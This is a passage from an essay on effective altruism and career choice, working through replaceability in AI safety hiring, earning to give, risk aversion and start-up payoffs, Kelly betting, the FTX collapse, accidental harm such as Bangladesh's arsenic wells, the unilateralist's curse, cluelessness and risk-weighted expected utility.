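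These questions have become pressing in AI safety research. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Someone with a good salary could donate money instead of retraining. If a year of retraining costs $50,000 that she could have given away, and her chance of a post is 2%, then getting the post has to be worth $2.5 million more to the cause than leaving it to the next candidate. That is possible if the payoffs are heavy-tailed but hard to believe otherwise. For a mid-career professional with high costs and no particular evidence of being exceptional, donating looks like the better bet.

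A 19-year-old student asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks may be significantly lower*, whether an average AI safety worker does less good than a dentist who gives $80,000 a year. One reply suggested asking organisations how much more they value their latest hire than the runner-up, which is the gap g in money. Another argued that a donor would need to give about $5 million a year to match a new researcher. That reply relied on an estimate that already allows for replaceability, but the estimate's creator warns that the results are very sensitive to unknown inputs. The $80,000 and $5 million figures differ by a factor of about 60, and the disagreement is largely about inputs that nobody has measured.

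Others replied that people can't know in advance who will end up in the tail. The student answered that forecasts may be heavy-tailed too, so people can often tell. The evidence on early signs of success in science and the arts falls between these two positions.

Employers and training programmes could settle much of this. They already know how many people apply and get through at each stage, and publishing those numbers by type of role and seniority would at least give applicants a base rate. To measure the gap between the people they hired and the runners-up, they would need to record how they rated both groups and follow them for several years. They could also compare earlier cohorts with later ones. Suppose a programme had five applicants per place three years ago and has a hundred now. If the newcomers resemble the earlier applicants, the average participant should be about twice as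 good as before with a thin tail, and about seven times as good with the heavy one. Careers advisers could help by tracking what became of the people they encouraged, including those who quit, and asking them what they sacrificed to try.

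## Giving money away, and how much risk that justifies

Someone who decides to donate money instead of competing for a post still has to choose between a safe salary and a gamble on becoming rich. That gamble can be bad for her and good for the people she wants to help. Suppose each unit in the running example is worth $100,000. The steady post then pays $1 million for sure, while the venture has a 9% chance of paying $5 million and a 1% chance of paying $200 million, for an average of $2.45 million.

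If she spends the money on herself, each extra million adds less to her life than the one before. Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, to measure how quickly the value falls. To someone with wealth W, an extra dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/W^γ. If γ is 0, she is risk-neutral. If γ is 1, value is logarithmic and every doubling of wealth is worth the same. If γ is 2, doubling her wealth makes the next dollar worth a quarter as much to her.

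The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person would find as good as the gamble. For someone with $1 million in savings and a γ of 1, the venture's certainty equivalent is about $239,000, so she should take the steady post.

Now suppose that every dollar goes to a cause that already has $10 billion, and that money has logarithmic value to the cause as well. The venture's certainty equivalent is then $2.43 million, almost as much as its average payoff. This is because $200 million would add only 2% to the cause's money, whereas it would multiply her savings by 201.

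### What founders earn

Real start-ups pay their founders in much this way. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward followed thousands of venture-backed American companies and estimated what the founders' shares were worth when the company was sold, went public or failed. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012) reproduces their figures in 2006 dollars.

| Final value of the founders' shares | Share of companies | Share of all founders' wealth |
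|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 67.4% | 0.7% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| Over $100 million | 1.9% | 50.9% |

About 2% of the companies Hall and Woodward studied produced half of the wealth, and two-thirds left their founders with less than $1 million. The average team made $9.2 million, which is also the certainty equivalent for a risk-neutral team. The certainty equivalent falls to $2.0 million when relative risk aversion (γ) is 1, $0.9 million when it is 2 and $0.6 million when it is 3. Hall and Woodward treat 2 as the standard value, so an ordinary team should value its stake at about a tenth of the average.

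*The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2008) covers 20,961 companies and accounts for the salary that founders give up. Founders got nothing for their shares in 73% of cases, and the average gain per founder was $4.4 million. For someone with $1 million in assets who could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere, the certainty equivalent at a γ of 2 was only about $0.2 million. For someone with the same assets who could earn $600,000 elsewhere, it was minus $1.7 million.

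Founders would gain by giving up part of their payoff in the best outcomes in exchange for more money if they fail, and an investor with many companies could profit from the trade. But investors refuse because a founder with a guaranteed income has less reason to work hard. As a result, a founder with risk aversion of γ = 2 values a dollar of expected payoff due next year at 9 to 22 cents, compared with about 95 cents if it were discounted only for interest.

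### The bonus for people who give

In the 80,000 Hours article, Carl Shulman argued that people who donate can collect this difference. He imagined a Google engineer who donates $10,000 from his salary. The engineer could instead start a company and promise to donate, for example, half of any proceeds above $10 million. Vaccinating a tenth child does about as much good as vaccinating the first, so a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000 is about as good as giving $1,000 for sure.

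Based on the figures in the table, a team that made this promise would give about $3.6 million on average, although seven teams in eight would give nothing. Two engineers who each gave $10,000 a year would give about $80,000 over the four years a typical start-up takes. The promise would also be a small sacrifice for the founders. To someone with a γ of 2 and $1 million in savings, handing over $45 million of a $100 million win hurts about as much as losing $8,000 without the win.

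These figures describe founders who already had venture capital. Tomasik, in *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, guesses that a capable engineer has a 30% chance of getting it at each attempt and that each attempt takes 18 months, so getting it takes five years on average. Using a later version of Hall and Woodward's study, he estimates that a funded founder's shares and salary are worth about $6.5 million, or $680,000 for each year spent seeking funding and running the company. He also cites an estimate, which he thinks is too low, that between 0.2% and 4% of those who seek venture capital get it. Even at 4%, the average search would take more than 37 years, and the $6.5 million would come to about $155,000 a year. With his calculator's default settings, which assume some diminishing returns to donations, founding a company comes out slightly ahead of a salaried job,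 but other plausible settings reverse the order.

Even where start-ups do pay more, part of the apparent bonus can come from successful founders giving away a larger share of their income. Suppose nine founders in ten earn $50,000 a year and give a tenth of it, while the other earns $550,000 and gives half. Their average gift is $32,000, while someone with a safe salary of $100,000 who gives a tenth donates only $10,000. But the founders' average income is also $100,000, so the safe earner could match their average gift and keep $68,000. The founders keep either $45,000 or $275,000, which at a γ of 1 is as good as a sure $54,000. If average incomes are equal, the safe earner can therefore give as much and live better. Shulman's argument works only if the risky path pays more on average, by enough to cover the years without funding.

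### Larger gifts for lucky outcomes

In practice, people may find it easier to give away a windfall than a third of an ordinary salary. In *Counterfactual Giving*, the philosopher Patrick Wu proposes that people with uncertain incomes decide in advance to give more if they are lucky and less if they are not. His example is an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo who earns $100,000, with a 25% chance of another $100,000 if the company goes public that year. Wu assumes that the value of her own spending is the square root of the amount she spends, which corresponds to a γ of 0.5.

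If she always gives 10%, she donates $12,500 on average. If she gives $50,000 when the company goes public and nothing otherwise, her average gift is the same, but she is slightly better off because she has more to spend when money is tight. If she instead gives about $59,000 when it goes public and nothing otherwise, she is as well off as under the 10% rule, and her average gift rises 18% to about $14,700.

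Wu proves that some plan of this kind beats a fixed 10% on both counts whenever income is uncertain and extra spending has diminishing value. Still, the plan doesn't make the uncertainty itself attractive, because with a sure income of $125,000, equal to the average of her uncertain income, the engineer could give about $15,400 and be just as well off.

The most serious pitfall Wu lists is insincerity, because a person can give less after bad luck and then break the promise to give more after good luck. He suggests announcing the plan publicly or asking friends to check. The plan can also weaken the motive to earn. That matters little for a junior engineer who can't affect whether Waymo goes public, but investors rely on a founder's desire for a large payoff. A founder who has promised to give away half of it needs to care about the donation almost as much as about the money.

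### Where risk neutrality about money ends

All of this assumes that a dollar does as much good after a large gift as before it. 80,000 Hours guesses that money has roughly logarithmic returns for a cause as a whole, and that a donor should be close to risk-neutral only if she is small compared with the cause's other donors and her gains and losses are unrelated to theirs.

If a cause already has W dollars, a gamble that is small by comparison has a certainty equivalent of roughly

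average − variance / (2W).

A 20% chance of giving $20 million averages $4 million. If the cause already has $10 billion, the deduction for risk is only about $3,200, so the gamble is worth about twice as much as a sure $2 million. Larger sums need the exact logarithmic formula. A 20% chance of $10 billion is worth 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139, while a sure $2 billion is worth ln 1.2 = 0.182, so the sure gift is better although both average $2 billion. A 20% chance of $20 billion is better than the sure $2 billion, but it is worth only as much as a sure $2.5 billion or so, although it averages $4 billion.

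A small cause reaches this point much sooner. With the same logarithmic returns, the venture in dollars beats the steady post only if the cause already has more than about $27 million. Tomasik (2013) advises donors to be risk-averse when they support a new charity with few other funders, because the charity's survival depends on the first money it receives and it would take years to use a windfall of millions.

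Tomasik also guesses that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million if he were giving it away. It had taken him years to find a few excellent charities with budgets of about $1 million, and he would need hundreds of them to use $1 billion. His guess matches logarithmic returns in a cause that already has about $150 million to $400 million. He adds that a very rich donor can do more good by focusing on her giving than by earning more. In 2016 Bill Gates had about $79 billion, so improving how well he gave it away by 0.05% a year was worth about $40 million, more than twice the $18.3 million that Microsoft's chief executive had earned the year before.

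### Other donors' luck

Paul Christiano argues in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) that even a small donor, whose own money will never change the total much, cannot ignore all this, because her gains and losses usually coincide with those of other donors. If shares rise 10%, people who own shares are richer and tend to give about 10% more, so her gains arrive when the cause needs the money less.

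Suppose a donor can make an investment that has an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $90,000. If no other donor holds it, it is worth $5,000 on average to a cause with $10 billion. Now suppose every other donor holds it too, so that the cause has $11 billion when she wins and $9.1 billion when she loses. With logarithmic returns, her $100,000 gain is then worth only as much as about $91,000 would be if the cause had $10 billion, and her $90,000 loss is as bad as losing about $99,000. Her own odds are the same, but the investment now costs the cause about $4,000 on average.

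Tomasik gives some evidence that donations move with markets. In 2008 and 2009, donations to Yale fell by 28% while the stock market fell by 38%. He doubts that this should change a donor's behaviour much, because the value of extra money declines far more slowly for a charity than for a person. Christiano still favours risky investments for altruists, since shares have historically returned far more than safe assets and he suspects that other altruists invest too cautiously.

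Christiano treats start-ups as a special case because much of a founder's risk, such as whether the company finds customers, has little to do with other donors' wealth. But new companies raise money more easily and sell for more when markets are booming, so founders share part of their risk with other donors. Two donors who join the same start-up share all of its risk, which is why Tomasik would have them join different ones.

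### Double or nothing

Repeated gambles show how much risk a risk-neutral donor would accept. Suppose a donor can bet repeatedly on a coin that doubles her stake 51% of the time and loses it 49% of the time. Staking everything each round multiplies her money by 1.02 on average, so after ten rounds the average is 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 times her starting sum. But she has anything left only if she wins all ten rounds, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The whole average comes from that case, in which she has 1,024 times her starting sum.

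The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the stake that makes the expected logarithm of wealth grow fastest. If she stakes a fraction f of her money, that growth per round is

0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 2%. The table shows what happens when she stakes a fixed fraction of her current money each time.

| Fraction staked each round | Average money after 1,000 rounds | Median money after 1,000 rounds |
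|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 times the start | 1.2 times the start |
| 4% | 2.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
| 100% | about 400 million times | 0 |

Over enough rounds, a person who follows the Kelly rule is almost certain to end up richer than one who stakes any other fixed fraction. It would still be rational for someone who valued each dollar equally to stake everything, as in the last row of the table, because the average keeps rising with the stake. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point in a 1979 paper. The Kelly rule is right for someone whose returns to money are logarithmic, and it may appeal to someone who cares about the typical result. This doesn't settle whether anyone should be risk-neutral about the good that money does.

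Even with logarithmic returns, the 2% applies to the cause's money, not the donor's own. If the cause has $10 billion, the best stake on a single toss is $200 million, so a donor with $1 million should stake all of it. If 200 such donors bet on the same toss, their stakes add up to that $200 million. A donor who holds half of the cause's money should stake 4% of her own.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

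Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a while the largest single source of money for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a version of the doubling bet in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The player has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and can keep playing.

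Bankman-Fried accepted the bet with the caveat that the two Earths must not interact, because otherwise humanity might have settled the second one anyway and the value would not really double. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to something enormously valuable. Cowen reprinted the exchange after Bankman-Fried's conviction, in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

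The caveat shows that Bankman-Fried understood diminishing returns. His answer was about the value of whole worlds, so it doesn't settle how he thought a donor should bet money. He came closer to that question on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that people trying to help the world would be over-represented "amongst the most and maybe least successful". The arithmetic of large gambles supports that prediction.

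FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. 80,000 Hours, which had presented him in an interview as a model of an ambitious career, withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse.

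The collapse doesn't show that his gambles had a negative expected value, since someone who keeps staking nearly everything will probably go bust even with favourable odds. It also doesn't show that risk neutrality leads to fraud, because we can't tell from one man's conduct how much his beliefs contributed, rather than his character or opportunities.

It does illustrate why the size of a donor matters. The case for near-neutrality rests on being one small donor among many, and he was one of the movement's two largest. His losses also coincided with those of the other, Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy. In 2022 cryptocurrencies crashed, and so did the shares of Meta and Asana, the companies behind Moskovitz's fortune.

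Most importantly, the money Bankman-Fried risked belonged to other people. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his fraud conviction, finding that he had spent customers' funds on property, political contributions and investments while assuring them that their money was safe. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, the court held that it made no difference whether he could have repaid them, as he claimed. Shulman's argument is about founders who risk their own salaries and savings, so FTX does not test it, because FTX's customers never agreed to the bet.

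## When a path could also do great harm

In the example so far, the venture could at worst have no effect. But many attempts to do good can leave the world worse off, and a person can't judge those by their best outcomes alone.

Suppose the venture also has a 0.5% chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, and its chance of achieving nothing falls to 89.5%. Its expected value is then

0.895 × 0 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 2,000 − 0.005 × 5,000 = 4.5 + 20 − 25 = −0.5.

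Adding a 1 in 200 chance of great harm means that a path once worth almost two and a half steady posts now does slightly more harm than good on average. The median result is still 0 and the best 10% of outcomes still average 245 units, so someone who ranks paths by their upside would rank this one as highly as before.

Past ventures probably wouldn't reveal the danger either. A hundred similar ventures would have a 61% chance of producing no disaster, along with about nine modest successes and one huge one. Yet the steady post is better if a venture's chance of disaster is above 0.29%, and it would take more than 1,000 ventures without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is lower.

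A founder who quits a failed project can't undo the damage it caused. Even with the option to return to the steady post after one period, the risk of disaster lowers the venture's value from 32.6 units to 7.6. Pooling doesn't remove the harm either, since a thousand founders would cause about five disasters between them.

How much this matters depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. If a failed venture could do at most 16 units of harm, the founder could ignore the downside, because the venture would still be worth 24.5 − 0.9 × 16 = 10.1 units even if every failure were that bad. If the harm can reach thousands of units, her decision depends on a tiny probability that she can hardly estimate.

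### How well-meant work does harm

The most obvious way to do harm is to run a programme that backfires. Scared Straight, an example Dalton and Vollmer give in a talk on avoiding accidental harm, aimed to reduce crime but increased it. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* lists several less visible ways.

A career path can do great harm by discrediting a whole field, as the collapse of FTX did to effective altruism. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that patients' infections fell sharply when doctors washed their hands. He then fell out with his colleagues, who came to see him as a crank and abandoned the practice, and thousands of patients died of infections over the following decades. Early choices can also be hard to undo. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted earning to give because the idea got easy publicity, and many people still think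 earning to give is the charity's top recommendation.

A founder can also do harm by crowding out someone better. Suppose she announces her venture, and a more capable rival, who would have had a 3% chance of the big success, takes a steady post instead. Together they can expect 24.5 + 10 = 34.5 units. If she had taken the steady post and he had founded the venture, they could have expected 10 + 64.5 = 74.5. Her announcement lowers their expected total by 40 units, and nobody will see the loss, even if her venture succeeds.

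80,000 Hours thinks the risk of doing harm is greatest in new fields without a reputation, an expert consensus or good feedback. It considers policy on advanced AI perhaps the riskiest area it recommends. It considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and established and can often measure its results. Global health has still had disasters.

### The wells of Bangladesh

Before the 1970s, people in Bangladesh drank surface water full of pathogens and suffered epidemics of diarrhoea. According to *Cutaneous Malignancy due to Arsenicosis in Bangladesh*, the government and international organisations then introduced shallow tube wells, which seemed to help. But many of the wells drew water from the depths where arsenic concentrations were highest. Raessler (2018), in *The Arsenic Contamination of Drinking and Groundwaters in Bangladesh*, blames this on a lack of chemical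 analyses.

There was a warning in 1983, when scientists recognised the same arsenic problem in neighbouring West Bengal, but *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years* dates its detection in Bangladesh to 1993. By the early 2000s, 97% of the population was drinking from an estimated 10 million tube wells, and about 35 million people were getting more arsenic than the national limit (*Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma*). *Navigating tensions between public and commercial interests* repeats an estimate that arsenic may cause nearly 43,000 deaths a year in the country.

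The attempt to fix the problem may have done serious harm as well. A public health campaign led about a fifth of the population to give up their backyard wells for less convenient sources, which were more likely to contain faecal bacteria. In *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) compared households that had a reason to switch with households in the same villages that did not. Child mortality was 46% higher among those the campaign had encouraged to switch. In a later brief, Buchmann and colleagues report no measurable effect of arsenic on adults' life expectancy. That is hard to reconcile with 43,000 deaths a year, so it is uncertain whether the wells did harm on balance and, if so, how much.

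The wells looked like a success for about twenty years. More years of the same record would not have revealed the arsenic, but a chemical test would have.

### The most optimistic person decides

The wells needed the cooperation of governments and large agencies, but sometimes one person can cause a disaster. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, partly for hunting. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

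Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each launch a project, and each judges its value with some error, the project goes ahead as long as the most optimistic of them thinks it is worthwhile. Harmful projects therefore happen too often, even when everyone means well and nobody's estimates are biased.

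Suppose a project would do 10 units of net harm. Each person's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and anyone whose estimate is above zero launches it. One person acting alone makes this mistake 16% of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. As with the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate decides, but here many people are judging a single project.

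The table compares some rules that four people could follow, for a project that does 10 units of harm and for one that does 10 units of good.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| Each acts only if her estimate is above 10 | 9% | 94% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 2% | 98% |
| Any two of them can block it | 1% | 88% |
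| Any one of them can block it | under 0.1% | 50% |

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of such projects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, four people who can't communicate do best when each acts only on an estimate above 10. For two people, the best threshold is 5.4. Sharing estimates works better, as long as the errors are independent. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides, as in the United Nations Security Council.

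80,000 Hours advises people to drop a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people still expect it to do significant harm. This is close to the fourth rule, which blocks about one good project in eight. 80,000 Hours also warns against confusing "harmful" with "useless", which is important for long shots because most people will rightly expect any given one to fail. Getting funding is only a weak safety check, since a founder who approaches ten funders needs just one of them to be too optimistic.

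One objection to deferring to peers is that progress often comes from people who ignore them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also concede that the curse may once have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends unilateral action more generally. Both sides could be right about different fields. The case for waiting is much stronger for leaking a document or releasing an organism, which can't be undone, than for a small pilot that the founder can shut down.

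### When nobody knows the sign

Asking others helps only if someone has a better idea of what will happen, and perhaps no one can judge the long-run effects of a career.

Some of this ignorance is harmless. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and this changes which children they conceive and everything those children go on to do. These effects will almost certainly outweigh the help itself. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that they cancel out when we compare the expected values of helping and not helping, because each effect is equally likely either way.

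Greaves thinks the problem is real when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is handing out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, but people disagree about whether it makes the population larger or smaller, and about whether growth would be good. Foreign charities may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. She mentions choosing a job as another case.

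Suppose the venture's direct effects are worth 24.5 units, as before, but reasonable people put the expected value of its long-run effects anywhere from −30 to +30. Its total value is then between −5.5 and 54.5. For now, suppose the steady post is worth 10, with no such uncertainty about its long-run effects.

One response is to settle on a precise best guess. If the guess for the long-run effects is zero, the founder should choose the venture. Greaves allows that this response may be right. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats a person's probabilities in such cases as fragile, meaning that more evidence or thought could easily change them. But a guess of −15 would reverse the decision, and the founder may have no better reason to guess 0 than −15.

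Another response is to use a set of probability estimates instead of one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this with a rule that one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate. The founder may then choose either path. Mogensen applies the rule to two charities, one that grants wishes to sick children at about $7,500 each and another that distributes bed nets and saves a child's life for about $4,500. He argues that even a tiny effect on the risk of human extinction could outweigh the direct benefits of either, and that nobody knows whether that effect would raise or lower the risk. So someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. He admits he can't prove our probabilities should be so widely spread, and is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right.

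This rule can also permit the mistake of passing up a sure gain. Mogensen discusses an example by the philosopher Adam Elga in which one bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a precise probability for the claim will want at least one of the bets, but someone who gives it a range of probabilities from below 40% to above 60% may turn down one and then the other.

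A third response is to prefer robust options, which look good from many points of view. 80,000 Hours recommends actions that seem good on several models of the situation, or very good on one and roughly neutral on the others. This rule favours the steady post in our example, but only because we assumed that the post had no uncertain long-run effects. Distributing bed nets is among the steadiest kinds of altruistic work, yet it is Greaves's main example of cluelessness. If the steady post's long-run effects also range from −30 to +30, it is worth between −20 and 40, and is no more robust than the venture.

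Greaves points out that most people make everyday decisions with the same structure, such as whether to have children, without paralysis. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, concludes that altruists should accept that their aims only partly determine what they ought to do. That seems reasonable for careers. Doubts that apply to nearly every path are a poor reason to choose the cautious one, much weaker than a particular harm that someone can name and look into.

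### Removing harmful options first

80,000 Hours advises people to deal with harmful paths before aiming high. If the venture has a 0.5% chance of disaster, following this advice loses nothing, because the steady post is better anyway. If the chance is only 0.1%, the venture is worth 24.5 − 5 = 19.5 units, and ruling it out in favor of the steady post loses 9.5 units. As the chance of disaster approaches zero, the loss approaches 14.5 units.

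A founder who could tell 0.1% from 0.5% would do better to calculate, but few can tell the difference. If she thinks they are equally likely, the average chance is 0.3% and the venture is worth 9.5, slightly less than the steady post. She also has reason to suspect she is underestimating the danger. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* tentatively suggests that extreme harms may be more likely than extreme benefits because there are more ways for things to go wrong.

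Changing the plan is often better than dropping it, and this might have been true of the wells. Suppose spending a year on testing and outside review means giving up 4 units of value but cuts the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.05%. The venture is then worth 24.5 − 4 − 2.5 = 18 units.

Taken literally, a rule against paths that could do great harm would exclude almost every career, since even a doctor or a civil servant has some small chance of causing it. 80,000 Hours concedes that the paths with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too, and recommends weighing them case by case. It also expects warnings about harm to have the most influence on cautious people, who need such warnings least. If careful founders leave a dangerous field and careless ones stay, the warnings could make that field more dangerous.

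### Moral limits on harmful work

Another reason to avoid harmful paths doesn't depend on getting the odds right. Most people think it wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five, even though more people would live. For similar reasons, 80,000 Hours advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm. Someone who believes that only consequences matter could be wrong. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned toward that view.

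Few people think the limits are absolute. 80,000 Hours suggests, based on its reading of the literature, that serious harm may become permissible when the benefits are about 100 times as large, or 10 to 1,000 times depending on one's moral views. If the harm is a side effect, or the people affected consent to the risk, benefits 2 to 5 times as large may be enough.

If someone earns $200,000 in finance and gives $50,000 a year to buy bed nets, 80,000 Hours estimates that the gift does over 50 times as much good as an average job in finance does harm. That is less than 100 times, so the details matter. Trading against wealthy investors who know the risks is probably acceptable, but deceiving people to sell them mortgages is not. The harm is also heavy-tailed, so some jobs do far more of it than the average. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, cites a Wall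 Street veteran who thinks the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the damage.

A common defence of such jobs is that someone else would do them anyway. That reduces a worker's counterfactual harm, but it is a weaker defence when the job breaks a rule against deceiving people, because the worker still deceives them.

It is less clear how these limits apply to a small risk of disaster. If the venture has a 0.1% chance of doing 5,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 5 units, and its expected benefits are about five times that. This may be enough to justify the venture if the harm would be an unintended side effect, but not if the founder would be using people as a means to her goal.

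## Risk aversion about the good itself

Many people would turn down even a venture that can't hurt anyone if it had a 90% chance of achieving nothing. They usually call themselves risk-averse, but the term covers three attitudes that can lead to opposite choices. A person can be risk-averse about her own life, and want a reliable income and work she can look back on with satisfaction. She can be risk-averse about how good the world is, and care more about avoiding terrible futures than about reaching wonderful ones. Or she can be risk-averse about the good she does herself, and dislike the chance that her own work will achieve nothing. Philosophers call this last attitude difference-making risk aversion.

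Risk aversion about one's own life needs little defence. A founder who prefers a salary to a small chance of a fortune isn't making a mistake, and she can take the steady job for that reason without believing it does more good. The other two attitudes are views about how to do good, and philosophers disagree about both.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Whether expected utility theory allows caution about the good depends on how one reads it. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that if maximising the average is a basic rule, and saving twice as many lives is twice as good, a person must be risk-neutral about lives. If the theory rests only on the axioms, she can be cautious by setting her utility to, say, the square root of the number of lives saved.

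The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks there is another way to be cautious. Someone may value the thousandth life saved as much as the first and still give more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the first reserve seems sensible, although she would see 50 on average at the other.

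Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows that choice. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting at least xₖ. In the form that Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives it, the value of an option is

x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

The person starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much, and then adds the value of each improvement, multiplied by a weight. The risk function r sets that weight from the probability of reaching the improvement, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 10% chance gets a weight of only 1%. Buchak calls a person risk-avoidant when her risk function curves upwards, as p² does.

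With r(p) = p², the venture is worth

0 + 0.10² × 50 + 0.01² × 1,950 = 0.5 + 0.195,

or about 0.7 units, against 10 for the steady post. Imagining the venture run twice, and keeping only the worse of the two results, gives the same number on average.

Much milder caution is enough to reject the venture. If r(p) = pᵏ, the two paths are equally good when k is about 1.22. Someone with that risk function would value an even chance of 100 units the same as a sure 43, and anyone who would accept less than 43 for that chance should take the steady post. The option to quit after one failed period raises the break-even k to about 1.84, which lowers the equivalent sure amount to 28. With that option, the venture is worth 9.6 even if r(p) = p².

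The best-known evidence that people weigh outcomes this way is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, whatever their utility function, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. Someone who values money at its square root and has r(p) = p² would make both choices.

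Defenders of expected utility reply that people who would regret missing a sure million are choosing between different outcomes, one of which includes the regret. If Buchak is right, rationality doesn't settle how much risk a person should accept. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) argues likewise that a person can be anywhere from extremely risk-averse to extremely risk-seeking without being irrational. On this view, neither the founder who values the venture at 0.7 nor the one who values it at 24.5 has made an error.

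### Insurance and lottery tickets

Someone who is risk-avoidant about how well the world goes won't always favour the option with a sure result. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected value. A steady programme makes ordinary futures slightly better. An insurance programme makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. A lottery programme slightly raises the chance of something wonderful, such as settling other planets.

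Suppose the world has a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −100 units, a 5% chance of a triumph worth 100, and is otherwise worth 0. The steady programme adds 1.11 units if neither happens. The insurance cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the lottery raises the chance of triumph by the same amount. Each adds about 1 unit on average, but people with different risk functions value them very differently.

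| Programme | Gain if r(p) = p | Gain if r(p) = p² (risk-avoidant) | Gain if r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lottery | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If the options do equal good on average, the risk-avoidant person ranks the insurance first and the lottery last, and the risk-seeking person does the reverse. Neither attitude to risk is a reason to put the steady programme first, even though it is certain to help.

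Whether a risk-avoidant person should take the venture therefore depends on whether its big success would add a new good or prevent a disaster. So far the 2,000 units have been a new good added to an ordinary world. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of an epidemic that would cause a loss of 2,000 units, and that the venture's vaccine would prevent the whole loss. The odds and payoffs are the same as before, but the 2,000 units now come in the worst case, which a person with r(p) = p² weights at 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. To her this venture is worth 39.8 + 0.4 = 40.2 units, four times as much as the steady post.

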